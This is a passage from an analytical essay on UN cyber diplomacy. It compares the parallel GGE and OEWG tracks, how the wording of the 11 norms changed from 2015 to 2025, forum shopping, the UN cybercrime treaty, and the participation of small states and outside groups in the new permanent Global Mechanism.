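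Camino Kavanagh, who led the drafting in the GGE's secretariat, told Tiirmaa-Klaar that the two chairs had coordinated their approach to both processes. She named this as one of several reasons the processes succeeded, along with the shared secretariat and the consultations that both resolutions allowed. The meeting dates suggest how the coordination worked. ICT4Peace attended an OEWG meeting and a GGE meeting in the same week of December 2019. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors UN disarmament talks, reports in *Group of Governmental Experts on advancing responsible state behaviour in cyberspace* that Patriota, the GGE's chair, held one of his two consultations with all member states just before the experts first met and planned the other for the days before their last session.

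| Date | OEWG | GGE |
|---|---|---|
| 2–6 December 2019 | Informal meeting with companies, academics and civil society | Consultation open to all member states |
| 9–13 December 2019 | | First session |
| February 2020 | Second substantive session | Second session |
| 12 March 2021 | Adopts its report | |
| 5–9 April 2021 | | Third session |
| 24–28 May 2021 | | Fourth session; adopts its report |
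| 1–2 June 2021 | A second OEWG holds its organisational session | |

The pandemic did not change the planned order of the reports, and the experts held two of their four formal sessions after the OEWG had finished. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), they welcomed the OEWG's report and described their own task as providing "an additional layer of understanding" of what earlier groups had agreed. In his foreword, the Secretary-General calls the two groups' work complementary, as a UN official could be expected to. The sequence was useful in practice, because it let the experts start from a common text that the United States, Russia and China had all accepted a few weeks earlier. The experts then wrote guidance on carrying out each of the 11 norms.

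Australia's expert, Johanna Weaver, who took part in both negotiations, also described a first, inclusive agreement that a smaller group could then repeat in more detail. According to Tiirmaa-Klaar, Weaver helped connect the two groups by moving to New York for three months during the pandemic and mediating between the main players in the final stages of both.

One problem was that only 25 states had written the added detail. The rest of the membership took it up later. CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report* summarises a 2025 draft of the second OEWG's final report, in which states reaffirm the 2021 GGE report and the earlier ones. The second OEWG also drew on the experts' guidance to draft a checklist for carrying out the norms. According to Allison Pytlak's contribution to the RUSI collection, the checklist had wide support, but states left it out of the final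 report as part of a compromise and passed it to the Global Mechanism for further discussion.

### Two groups, each hostage to the other

Russia had staked some of its reputation on the open format and the United States on the closed one, and each could block a report in the other's group. Tiirmaa-Klaar writes that many participants saw the two processes as closely linked, and calls the situation a nerve-racking "hostage situation".

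A simple calculation, with invented odds, shows what such a link does. Suppose each group has a 50% chance of agreeing on a report.

| | Both groups report | Only one reports | Neither reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groups are independent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| The groups succeed or fail together | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Linking the groups therefore makes it more likely that both succeed, but removes the possibility that one might succeed if the other fails. According to the pressure argument, the link also makes agreement itself more likely, because a government that blocks one report now risks losing both.

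The order of the reports tested this. Some observers feared that Russia and its partners would cooperate until the OEWG had its report, then let the GGE fail and claim that their format was superior. Once the OEWG had adopted its report in March 2021, the United States could no longer retaliate by blocking it, but Russia still allowed the GGE to finish. One possible reason is that Russia would still need American cooperation in the second OEWG, which it had also proposed and which was to open four days after the GGE ended. Russia also obtained a sentence about the new group in the GGE's report. According to Tiirmaa-Klaar, Western states got text on international law, China got text on supply chains, and developing countries got text on cooperation and capacity-building.

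Weaver puts more weight on pressure from other countries. In the OEWG, "middle-ground" states repeatedly said in public that ending without a result was not an option. The group had a good draft, and no great power wanted to be blamed for blocking it. This pressure depends on an audience, so it is as much an advantage of the open format as of having two groups.

A rival explanation is the state of relations between the great powers. During the GGE's last week, Washington and Moscow announced that their presidents would meet in June, and Tiirmaa-Klaar believes this gave both governments a motive to agree. The announcement cannot explain the OEWG's success in March. The change of American administration in January might have helped both groups, as she thinks an earlier one helped the 2010 report. But Christopher Painter, formerly the top US cyber diplomat, told her that relations were still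 poor in 2021, and that the two countries had also agreed in 2015, after Russia's first invasion of Ukraine. He thinks they can agree when both see a strategic interest in doing so. The pressure argument is plausible on this evidence, but nobody can say how much of the result it explains.

### Convergence, or the 2015 text again?

Two consensus reports might show that governments' views had moved closer together, or only that governments could still agree to repeat what the experts had written in 2015.

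Lauber's account partly supports the sceptics. He hoped the report would go beyond repeating the GGE's findings and include new proposals, even where states disagreed about them. Some governments objected, so the proposals went into the chair's summary instead. He called the agreed part a "reconfirmation" of the experts' earlier work. A draft that the United Nations (2020) circulated ten months before the report's adoption already described the group as building on the GGE reports. Ponta found the language of both final reports very cautious, and neither report groundbreaking on international law.

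The defenders can reply that repetition was an achievement after the failure of 2017. Lauber sensed a strong desire to restore the consensus of 2015 as a basis for further work. Most of the states in the OEWG had also never negotiated these commitments before, so they were not repeating themselves.

To separate the two readings, we can check whether governments gave up positions they had defended in 2017. Some did on the law of war. The 2021 GGE, whose members included Russia and China, acknowledged that this law applies to cyber operations during armed conflict. Two months earlier, the OEWG had left the point out of its agreed text. Ponta names Cuba, China and Belarus among the states that opposed it, and of these only China sat on the GGE. China's acceptance is therefore evidence of a real change in position, but the reports may differ partly because other opponents were not on the GGE.

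Eugene Tan, a Singapore-based researcher, reports in the Digital Watch collection that most states vigorously resisted attempts in the second OEWG to roll back earlier commitments. This suggests that the newcomers had come to regard the framework as their own, since few governments would defend wording they had repeated only to avoid a failure. Pytlak, however, describes a small and vocal group that continued to contest the framework's legitimacy and pressed for a new legal instrument.

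Finally, if governments have converged, they should be willing to explain what the rules mean, and their explanations should become more alike. More than 30 countries, the African Union and the European Union have submitted formal positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to Nemanja Malisevic of Microsoft. These positions go well beyond repeating a sentence from 2015, but their number does not show how far they agree. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* finds that the new forum has inherited the whole agreed framework along with the unresolved disagreements of the previous two decades, including whether the existing rules are sufficient.

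## Did the agreed cyber rules get weaker?

Critics in 2018 feared that a second track would dilute the 11 norms. The texts are public, so anyone can check whether it did. The baseline is the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which puts the norms in one section and the experts' views on international law in another. Resolution 73/27 followed in 2018. The first OEWG adopted the United Nations' *Final Substantive Report* (2021) in March of that year, and the last GGE finished its report in May. A second OEWG met from 2021 to 2025 and ended with the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025).

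States treat these reports as cumulative and reaffirmed the earlier ones in 2025, so a passage missing from the newest text still belongs to the agreed framework. Formally, states have withdrawn nothing since 2015. But diplomats often cite the latest text, and a commitment that nobody has repeated for years is easier to ignore. The table therefore compares each document's own text with the 2015 wording. "Dropped" means the drafters left a passage out, not that states cancelled it.

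| Disputed point | GGE report, 2015 | Resolution 73/27, 2018 | OEWG report, March 2021 | GGE report, May 2021 | OEWG report, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 norms | Recommendations "for consideration by States" | Blurred: 13 rules, with statements of law mixed in | Kept: endorsed as a set, four restated | Sharpened: all 11 in full, with guidance | Kept: endorsed as a set, five restated |
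| Law of war | Four principles, but not the name of the law | Dropped | Dropped | Sharpened: names humanitarian law | Kept: quotes the sentence of May 2021 |
| Self-defence and countermeasures | "Inherent right" to take lawful measures; no mention of countermeasures | Dropped | Dropped | Kept: right "noted again" | Not sharpened: a test for what counts as force cut from the drafts |
| Human rights | A norm and a legal duty | Kept: norm in full | Blurred: general mentions only | Sharpened: warns about mass surveillance | Blurred: norm not restated, rights listed as a topic for discussion |
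| Critical infrastructure | Three norms, no sectors named | Kept | Sharpened: adds health care | Sharpened: adds a longer list, including elections | Blurred in part: health care gone, undersea cables added |
| Proposals for new norms | "Could be developed over time" | Sharpened: OEWG may "introduce changes" | Kept | Kept | Kept, but not among the recommendations |
| Calls for a binding treaty | Absent | Absent | Added, as an idea without full agreement | Added: possible "if appropriate" | Kept: quotes the OEWG's sentence of 2021 |

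The agreed cyber rules did not weaken steadily. The GGE's report of May 2021 has the strongest wording on four of the seven points, and most of the weaker passages are in the documents before and after it.

### How resolution 73/27 changed the list

The UN General Assembly resolution repeats most of the 11 norms word for word. The drafters changed the list mainly by moving sentences into it. In 2015 the experts had listed the norms, which are about what states *should* do, separately from six points of law, which are about what states *must* do. The drafters attached the legal point on attribution to the norm on incidents, and the one on proxies to the norm on the use of a state's territory.

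The sentence about substantiating accusations came from the first of these entries. Russia did not invent it, since the 2015 experts, including the American, had already agreed to it as a comment on the law. The entry on proxies even constrains governments that let criminal hackers work for them, which Western states have often accused Russia of doing. But the drafters left out the two legal points closest to the 2017 dispute, namely the "inherent right" to take lawful measures and the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. The resulting list helped a government accused of an attack more than one that wanted to respond to it. Canada therefore had some basis for complaining that the excerpts distorted the reports, although almost every excerpt was genuine.

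The resolution also made the norms' legal status less clear. The experts had offered "voluntary, non-binding" recommendations, but the Assembly welcomed a "set of international rules, norms and principles" and mentioned only in the preamble that they were voluntary. With "must" and "should" now in the same list, a reader could no longer easily tell which items were law. The ambiguity suited governments that wanted to turn the norms into a treaty.

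Some observers saw little change. Arvind Gupta, writing for the Vivekananda International Foundation, an Indian think tank, simply reported in 2019 that the resolution included the 11 norms. A government that had never sat on a GGE would probably have found the differences hard to spot.

### What the first OEWG restored

Resolution 73/27 required the OEWG to develop the rules in the resolution's own list, but in their report the members kept to the experts' original list, which they described as "11 voluntary, non-binding norms". In four places they mentioned both resolution 73/27 and the Assembly's 2015 resolution, which had endorsed the experts' norms by consensus, and each time they only "acknowledged" resolution 73/27. They also left out its language on false news and hostile propaganda.

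Two months later, the GGE largely restored the earlier arrangement by moving the sentences on accusations and proxies back to the section on law. But its guidance on the norm about incidents kept a trace of the Russian arrangement by advising victims to base their assessment on "substantiated facts". Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* notes that states still refer to the resolutions that set up the two OEWGs, including resolution 73/27, and that these do not entirely match the expert reports. In 2025, states again referred to the second OEWG's power to change the norms.

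The report was still not strong after the list was restored. Paul Meyer, the former Canadian diplomat who had criticised the 2018 votes, wrote in ICT4Peace's *The OEWG Final Report* (2021) that the section on norms was "treading water". He noted that the recommendation against damaging critical infrastructure repeated the 2015 norm, and asked whether repeating it would make anyone respect it when reports of states damaging such infrastructure were increasing. The report never used the word "accountability". The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for a sentence affirming that humanitarian law applies and said this would not condone cyber warfare, but states rejected it.

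There were a few gains. States named medical facilities as infrastructure to protect, which the 2015 experts had not done, and agreed on principles for helping one another build expertise. They also endorsed a voluntary survey, proposed by Australia and Mexico, in which governments report how they carry out the norms. Meyer counted the survey as the only substantive proposal to win endorsement. The norms' status also rose slightly. The 2015 experts offered them for consideration, while both groups in 2021 called on states to "avoid and refrain from" conduct not in line with them.

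### The guidance of May 2021

In the United Nations report of May 2021, the experts repeated each norm in full and followed it with guidance, 50 paragraphs in all. In the order in which the norms appear, they advised states to:

1. set up national arrangements for managing crises, and survey how well they carry out the norms;
2. weigh an incident's technical features, scale and wider context, and consult the other state concerned;
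3. take reasonable steps to stop a wrongful act once they know that it is coming from or passing through their territory;
4. agree procedures for collecting, storing and sharing online evidence of crime and terrorism;
5. follow newer UN resolutions on human rights, and bear in mind the harm that arbitrary or unlawful mass surveillance does to privacy;
6. treat sectors such as health care, energy, water, finance and elections as examples of the infrastructure that the norm protects;
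7. decide which of their own infrastructure is critical, and cooperate across borders where it serves several countries;
8. use common templates to ask for help and to answer such requests;
9. require suppliers to build security into their products, and prohibit hidden functions such as backdoors;
10. protect researchers who look for vulnerabilities from legal action, and curb the commercial trade in vulnerabilities;
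11. declare publicly that they will not use their emergency response teams for attacks.

Much of this advice is optional, worded with verbs such as "could" and "may consider". It still makes the norms easier to apply, because a government can now ask another whether it has a procedure for answering requests, or whether it acknowledged a warning. Under the guidance on the third norm, a state that receives a warning should act, but only within its capacity, and it is not expected to monitor everything on its networks. A government that tolerates hackers could use these limits as an excuse, but Ponta sees more promise in them. She hopes that states will eventually accept a binding legal duty to take reasonable steps, which would be unlikely if poor countries could not fulfil it.

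The experts moved furthest on the law of war. They noted that international humanitarian law "applies only in situations of armed conflict" and recalled the four principles of 2015. The word "only" reassured governments that did not want the law of war to govern everyday hacking. The experts added that recalling the principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict", which answered the main objection of 2017. They left open how and when the principles apply, so a military lawyer still could not tell from the text whether deleting a hospital's data counts as an attack.

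The experts did little more than repeat the careful 2015 wording on self-defence, and they never mentioned countermeasures by name. Their guidance on incidents comes closest, saying that a victim's response should respect its obligations under the Charter and other international law, including the law on wrongful acts. Lawyers usually treat countermeasures as part of that law, so governments that accept countermeasures can argue that the guidance covers them, while opponents can point out that it doesn't mention them.

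### What states cut in 2025

All UN members had to agree on the second OEWG's text by 2025. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* compares the wording of successive drafts and shows what each camp gave up.

Under the first draft, a cyber operation would count as a use of force if its scale and effects were comparable to those of a non-cyber use of force. The EU, Britain, Australia, South Korea and others supported this test, but Russia, Cuba and Iran opposed it, and it was removed. Western governments prevailed on a different issue. China, Iran, Pakistan and others wanted to commit states to using these technologies for "exclusively" peaceful purposes, but the final text refers to peaceful purposes without the word "exclusively". The United States raised the problem of states planting malware in one another's infrastructure for later use, but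 could not get it into the report.

None of these cuts removed anything from the 2015 report. One other deletion comes closer to weakening the rules. In March 2021 states concluded that conduct inconsistent with the framework, including its voluntary norms, "undermines international peace and security". A 2025 draft included that sentence, but negotiators removed it. The final text instead describes commitment to the framework as fundamental to dealing with threats, which encourages good conduct but doesn't give victims the language the old sentence did for criticising bad conduct.

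The treatment of infrastructure is similar. Russia opposed naming sectors such as health care, energy and finance, arguing that this could imply a single approach for all countries. The final report refers instead to incidents that target "specific sectors". In the main text, states stress the importance of protecting infrastructure and describe the harm that attacks can do, but the norm against such attacks is in a footnote. In the first OEWG's report, it was a recommendation.

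The language on human rights weakened more. States restated five norms in their 2025 report but left out the one on human rights, and respect for those rights appears in a list of legal topics that governments had proposed for discussion. Digital Watch lists more than a dozen countries, along with the EU and the African Group, that had pushed for clearer references. The norm still stands because states endorsed all 11 as a set, but someone who read only the 2025 report would not learn what it requires.

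Digital Watch also counts humanitarian law among the omissions. The report adds no new wording on it and leaves out a detailed proposal by 13 countries, including Brazil, Germany and Senegal. But it does quote the GGE's sentence from May 2021 that this law applies only in armed conflict. The first OEWG had been unable to include any such sentence, so the experts' wording was now in a text that the whole membership adopted. The sentence directly before it comes from the first OEWG and mentions possible "additional legally binding obligations", which Russia and its partners wanted. The pairing looks like an exchange, although the report does not explain it.

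In a few places, states went beyond the earlier reports. Under the norm on supply chains, they proposed safeguards against the misuse of commercial hacking tools and urged manufacturers to put product security ahead of speed to market. They dropped an earlier proposal for oversight of those tools. They also kept the possibility of new norms open, as in every report since 2015, but did not recommend any.

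### The high-water mark

RUSI's *UN Norms* concludes that the 2015 agreements remain the "high-water mark" of UN cyber negotiations. This is correct for the list of norms. States have not added a twelfth norm in more than ten years, and in the second OEWG they adopted neither the proposal on access to technology nor the one on countermeasures. The conclusion is less convincing for the law of war and practical guidance, where the 2021 GGE went further than its predecessor.

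RUSI attributes the stagnation largely to the major powers' positions rather than to the number of groups. It argues that no major power is willing to give up offensive cyber operations, and that all of them kept espionage and warfare largely out of the negotiations. Some Western governments were content with the deadlock over the law of war because it preserved their freedom of action. RUSI does think that wide participation makes meaningful agreement harder, but this criticism applies to open groups whether or not an expert group runs beside them. It also credits the second OEWG with confirming the 11 norms as the definition of responsible behaviour.

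Another objection is that the wording hardly matters. Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy*, calls the reaction to the final report out of proportion to what the process achieved. He describes the 11 norms as "perfunctory, self-evident truths" that states routinely flout. Cybercrime has grown since governments agreed not to let attackers use their territory, and the planting of malware in infrastructure also seems to have got worse. He suspects that the norms reflect what diplomats are prepared to say, while military and intelligence agencies in the same governments act independently. If he is right, the norms were weak in practice from the start, and comparing the texts will miss the main problem. But breaking a clear rule does not dilute its wording, and others can still cite the rule when they accuse a government of breaking it.

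Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) calls the agreement on a permanent forum a major achievement, but asks "Consensus at what cost?" The drafts suggest that the text mainly lost human rights content and legal precision. Whether the agreement was worth those losses depends on what the forum does with the subjects that states postponed.

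The most favourable account comes from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, edited by Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), draws on 3,210 statements by states, 912 written statements and 198 working papers. The study finds the most concrete progress in confidence-building, above all a worldwide directory of contacts whom governments can reach after an incident. It also reports that states increasingly treated capacity-building as a condition for carrying out the whole framework. It is more reserved about norms, finding that disagreement over whether to apply the old ones or write new ones did not prevent consensus on the framework but limited what the group could add. UNIDIR gave the OEWG substantive support and so has an interest in its reputation. Still, its finding on norms is close to RUSI's, and the gains it stresses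 are outside the list of norms, so the critics' charge of dilution does not apply to them.

### Would a single track have done better?

Blaming the split for this slow progress requires showing that a single group would have achieved more. The UN Group of Governmental Experts of 2016–17 had no rival group, yet it was still considering drafts on the final day of its last formal meeting and could not agree on any. States have made barely any progress in later texts on self-defence and countermeasures, two of the subjects that divided the group, but that deadlock began before the split.

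At least one idea that the single group failed to agree on in 2017 was adopted after the split into two tracks. The group's members had been close to agreeing on how one state should notify another of an incident. Under the 2021 guidance, a victim state should notify the state from which an attack is coming, and that state should acknowledge the message. The split did not produce this idea, but the second track did not stop governments from agreeing on it.

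The overall record supports the same conclusion, though the numbers are small. Three of the five expert groups before the split produced a substantive report, and all three groups since have. Agreement may have become easier because the groups attempted less. That explanation fits the OEWG's March 2021 report fairly well, but not the GGE's May report, in which the experts named a body of law that earlier groups had avoided.

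The losses of 2025 also don't fit the theory that parallel tracks weaken norms. The last GGE had finished four years earlier, and the second OEWG had no expert group beside it, so no government could win concessions there by threatening to move the discussion to a GGE. Any member state could have blocked either OEWG report, and both are vaguer on human rights than the report that 25 experts wrote in between. A critic could still blame the split indirectly, since it introduced the open format in 2018, but that is an argument about who should write the rules. It would apply equally if the UN had replaced the GGE with an OEWG and never run the two together.

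## Did states move between forums, and who could follow both?

Governments can play one forum off against another even when the wording of the rules stays the same, so the charge of forum shopping has to be tested separately. The evidence is how states voted in 2018 and where they took their proposals afterwards.

### The states that backed both

The Assembly adopted Russia's resolution on 5 December 2018. It did not vote on the American resolution until late on Saturday, 22 December, because it had to wait for its budget committee to finish. The record of the UN General Assembly's *65th plenary meeting* (2018) gives the result of the second vote, and the United Nations' *Resolutions of the 73rd session* lists both resolutions.

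| | Russian text (73/27) | American text (73/266) |
|---|---|---|
| For | 119 | 138 |
| Against | 46 | 12 |
| Abstaining | 14 | 16 |
| Not voting | 14 | 27 |

The two yes totals add up to 257, 64 more than the UN's 193 members, so at least 64 states must have voted for both texts. The true number is probably higher, because it would be exactly 64 only if all 74 states that did not support the Russian text had supported the American one.

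Probably no more than 92 states voted for both the Russian and American texts. The American text received 138 votes, which likely included all 46 states that voted against the Russian one. The Association for Progressive Communications wrote that most member states backed both, but that would take 97 states. A safer estimate is between a third and just under half of the membership.

The roll call on the American text also shows that Russia's partners did not vote as a bloc. Of the eight members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation at the time, only Russia and China voted against. India, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan voted in favour, Pakistan abstained and Kyrgyzstan did not vote. Belarus abstained, although it had called the proposed expert group narrow and closed. Malawi, the American text's only African sponsor, also abstained.

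The First Committee approved the Russian draft by 109 votes to 45, but several delegates regretted that two such similar drafts had gone to recorded votes, according to the United Nations. The Philippines urged Russia and the United States to work together so that the groups would not duplicate each other, Marconi and Greco report.

The votes alone don't show why a government supported both groups. It might have thought them complementary, wanted to avoid offending either sponsor, or wanted two forums to choose from later, which is what the critics feared.

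### Proposals that changed forums

If states were forum shopping, some would probably have taken proposals to the friendlier group, or revived in one group proposals that had failed in the other. The public record has few such cases, and none fits perfectly.

The earliest move predates both groups. Russia put points from the Shanghai bloc's code of conduct into its first draft resolution of 2018, trying to move rules from a friendly regional body to a less friendly one with more authority. Scholars' definitions put this closer to regime shifting than to forum shopping. Russia then dropped the points, so the attempt failed on the code itself.

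The law of war is a better match. The OEWG left it out of its March 2021 report, and the GGE, which did not include Cuba or Belarus, named it two months later. The GGE thus gave a blocked proposal another chance, but this helped the United States and its allies rather than the governments that critics had expected to benefit. It is also a weak case of forum shopping, because American officials had been pressing the point in an expert group since before the OEWG existed and did not abandon one forum for the other.

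The third case came in July 2025, at the final session of the second OEWG. According to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025), Iran and some of its partners questioned whether the report should treat the GGE reports as foundational texts. They belonged to a group of nine states, including Russia and China, that calls itself like-minded. They were trying to use the open forum to lower the standing of the closed forum's reports, which was awkward for Russia and China because their own experts had agreed to those reports. But the same states also wanted to remove references to the 2021 summary by the OEWG's chair, so they were not simply defending the open group against the closed one. The final report kept the GGE reports in the agreed framework.

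Western governments also moved texts, in the opposite direction. Marconi and Greco, drawing on work by Hofmann and Pawlak, write that the United States, Australia, Canada and the EU disliked the idea of the OEWG becoming the only venue. They feared sovereignty would become its main theme, and they decided to "defend and universalise" what the expert groups had agreed. The United States also had reservations about extending the OEWG's work to 2025. Each camp was protecting the texts it preferred, which is normal in diplomacy and would have happened even with one group.

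Forum shopping does the most harm when a state refuses to compromise in one group because the other exists. No documented case has come to light in the cyber groups. Russia had the opportunity in May 2021, because the OEWG had already reported, but it let the GGE finish. However, the GGE met in private and published no summaries of its meetings, so a government could have held out there for this reason without leaving a public record.

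### The cybercrime treaty

Russia did move a subject from one institution to another in the neighbouring field of criminal law. The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to outlaw a common list of computer crimes and help one another collect electronic evidence. It is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, but countries outside Europe may join by invitation. Russia was a member of the Council until 2022 but never joined the convention. It objected mainly to an article that lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if someone with lawful authority over the data consents.

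Because Russia was not a party to the convention, it had little prospect of rewriting it. It instead proposed a new treaty in the General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights and social questions. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a committee to draft the treaty. The Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024, and governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025.

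Many governments evidently backed Russia's forum in 2018 because they wanted to take part in it, even though they did not want all of Russia's rules. Russia won 119 votes that year for an open discussion of state behaviour, but only 79 in 2019 for a cybercrime treaty. Turnout was similar, with 179 states voting in 2018 and 172 in 2019.

This is competitive regime creation rather than forum shopping. Russia wanted different rules, not a favourable ruling on a single case. It could not get them from inside the old institution, and the Assembly's majority gave it a credible alternative. Morse and Keohane's term fits here in a way that it did not fit the GGE and the OEWG, because the Budapest Convention and the UN treaty come from different organisations and no shared parent body can merge them. Forum shopping may follow once the UN treaty is in force, because a prosecutor in a country that belongs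 to both treaties can then choose which one to invoke when asking for evidence.

Russia did not get everything it wanted by creating the rival. The drafting committee could decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, so Western states could not count on a veto and had good reason to stay and negotiate. They modeled much of the text on the Budapest Convention, and the final list of crimes is far shorter than the one in Russia's 2021 draft.

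Human rights organisations still regard the result as dangerous. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (OEWG & Global Mechanism)* lists a February 2024 call by civil society and industry for states to reject the draft as it stood, and an October 2024 letter urging the EU and its members to withdraw their support. The argument that authoritarian governments gain from rival forums is therefore stronger for cybercrime than for the 11 norms.

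Global Partners Digital treats the treaty as a separate process, concerned with policing and criminal law rather than with how states behave towards each other, so it should not be counted as a result of the GGE and OEWG running in parallel. The treaty negotiations did, however, compete with them for the same people's time.

### The burden on small delegations

Grigsby warned in 2018 that only the largest missions could follow both cyber groups properly. Between September 2019 and May 2021, the OEWG held three week-long sessions and a three-day informal meeting for outside organisations, and the GGE held four week-long sessions. A state on the GGE therefore had about seven and a half weeks of scheduled meetings, while any other state had about three and a half, plus two short consultations with the GGE's chair. For states outside the GGE, the main burden was preparation, which they would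 have faced even if the OEWG had been the only group.

The later period was arguably harder on small missions, although only one cyber security group was meeting. The second OEWG held 11 sessions in under four years, and Dominioni and Persi Paoli count 3,210 statements, or about 290 a session. The cybercrime committee was also at work for much of that time. In March 2023, Global Partners Digital published notes on an OEWG session and, six days later, its input for the next round of cybercrime treaty talks. A specialist organisation could follow both processes, but a mission where one diplomat covers all disarmament topics would struggle to.

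If parallel groups kept small states quiet, more of those states should have spoken once there was a single forum. The table sorts the states on two Digital Watch speaker lists by UN regional group. One list is for the opening meeting of the OEWG's last session in July 2025. The other comes from Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026).

| Regional group | UN members | States speaking, 7 July 2025 | States speaking, 30 March 2026 |
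|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 7 | 6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 7 | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 5 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 29 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 193 | 28 | 37 |

In March 2026, 38% of the Western group spoke, compared with 11% of African states and 9% of Latin American and Caribbean ones. The gap was narrower in July 2025, when the shares were 21%, 13% and 15%, in the same order. Two meetings are a small sample, and counting speakers understates the influence of states that speak jointly. In July 2025, for example, Nigeria spoke for the African Group and five of the other six African speakers endorsed its statement, while the EU spoke for 37 states. Joint statements are also one of the easier ways for a small mission to be heard. Both meetings took place years after the last GGE, so the parallel tracks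 cannot have caused the imbalance at either one.

There is also no sign in the overall numbers that moving to one track brought in many more governments. Ponta counted 68 participating states when the first OEWG adopted its report in 2021, while the GGE was still running. Digital Watch counted 61 in the Global Mechanism's opening exchange. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, and the pandemic affected the first.

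In March 2026, small states mostly asked for practical help. Nauru's delegate said the new forum's promise would depend on "the equity of its process and the accessibility of its support". The Dominican Republic wanted hybrid meetings for small states and others that find it hard to send people to New York. The Democratic Republic of the Congo asked the forum to protect the use of several languages. A delegation can also attend every meeting and still lack the expertise to change a text. Rwanda's delegate said that without capacity-building its participation "remains symbolic rather than substantive".

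Sponsorship has visibly changed who speaks. Women delivered 34 of the 68 statements that the chair counted, many of them through the Women in Cyber Fellowship, which pays for women diplomats from developing countries to attend. Each fellow still speaks for her own government, although the mostly Western governments that fund the fellowship could be suspected of trying to buy influence. The more serious weakness is that places depend on donors who can withdraw their money.

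Some kinds of participation take much less effort than attending talks. By July 2025, more than 115 states, about 60% of the UN's members, had joined the directory of contacts for use after an incident. That is nearly twice the number that took part in the exchange of March 2026, so interest in the subject extends well beyond the governments that are able to follow the talks.

### Access for companies and civil society

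Companies own much of the infrastructure the norms are meant to protect, and their engineers often discover attacks first. The GGE nonetheless admitted no observers, and Marconi and Greco note that its mandate allowed only informal consultations with non-state groups. Pytlak found that in late May 2019, days before the OEWG's organisational session, the UN had still not told the public who the GGE's members were or who would chair either group.

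The first OEWG gave outside organisations more access, mainly through a three-day informal meeting in December 2019, but states kept most of them out of its formal sessions. Disagreement over their participation continued into the second OEWG and was one reason the group switched to informal meetings early on. These allowed freer discussion, but delegations were unsure how they fitted the group's mandate and budget. In July 2025 Australia, Croatia and Turkey were still calling for wider access, while the like-minded group wanted to keep the restrictions, arguing that the process belonged to governments.

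The Global Mechanism's rules on outside participation are a compromise. According to Global Partners Digital, organisations that already have consultative status with the UN need only notify the secretariat. Others must apply, and a single member state's objection can keep them out unless consultations resolve it. Those admitted may attend the main meetings, speak in dedicated sessions and submit papers, but not negotiate. A government can therefore exclude a critic that lacks consultative status, such as a company or research group that has exposed its hacking.

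This is more access than anyone outside government had to the GGE, so the open format did not reduce outside access, contrary to what critics of authoritarian influence would predict. It is still far less access than companies want. At the March 2026 meeting, the International Chamber of Commerce complained that the absence of industry, civil society and technical experts "undermines the quality and credibility of outcomes". Such groups participate much more freely, alongside governments, in the UN's Internet Governance Forum. But that forum has no power to negotiate norms, and Marconi and Greco find that attempts to carry its ideas into intergovernmental talks have had limited success.

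## Why the cyber tracks became one

In July 2025, UN member states agreed by consensus to replace their temporary cyber groups with one permanent forum. It took them almost five years, and for much of that time Russia and its Western opponents were still passing rival resolutions in the General Assembly.

### A second open group

The next round of the rivalry began in October 2020, before either the GGE or the first OEWG had reported. France and Egypt, joined by 38 other countries and the European Union, proposed a Programme of Action, a permanent UN forum to help states carry out the framework they had already agreed on. It was modelled on a UN programme on small arms. Governments would adopt a founding document at a conference, meet regularly to work on practical problems, and review progress every few years. The forum would have no closing date, so it would continue even if states failed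 to agree on a report. The plan also offered a way out of the contest between the American and Russian groups. The United States, Russia and China were not among its original sponsors.

Days later, Russia proposed a resolution creating a second OEWG, to run from 2021 to 2025, saying it wanted the talks to continue after the existing groups finished. This was reasonable, since the failure of 2017 had left the UN without a cyber group for about two years. An open group with a long mandate was also a good place to press for a treaty, which a forum devoted to existing commitments might have delayed.

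Western governments objected that the first OEWG was supposed to advise on what should come next, and that the Assembly would now decide the question for it. The United States sponsored a competing text under which states would wait for both reports. Russia refused to give up the new group, but it revised its draft so that the group would start only after the first OEWG had finished. The revised draft also allowed for thematic subgroups, which resembled part of the French-Egyptian plan.

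Mráz and Filipová report that the First Committee approved the Russian draft by 104 votes to 50, with 20 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it on New Year's Eve with 92 votes in favour, down from 119 for Russia's text in 2018. But about 30 states were absent, and 18 of those had voted for the 2018 text, so the drop exaggerates how much support Russia had lost.

The states that had opposed the second OEWG took part in it anyway. Its mandate was to establish a regular UN dialogue on cyber security, whereas the first group had been asked only to study the possibility. Russia had won the argument about where states would design the permanent forum, but they had not yet agreed on the design.

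### One joint resolution, then rival votes again

In the autumn of 2021, after both groups had reported by consensus, the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. Its title combined those of their two earlier resolutions. The United States accepted the five-year OEWG that it had opposed a year before, and Russia accepted a text that welcomed the GGE's report alongside the OEWG's. These were small concessions, because the OEWG already existed and both governments had already agreed to both reports. The two governments put off the harder question of what would follow the OEWG in 2025.

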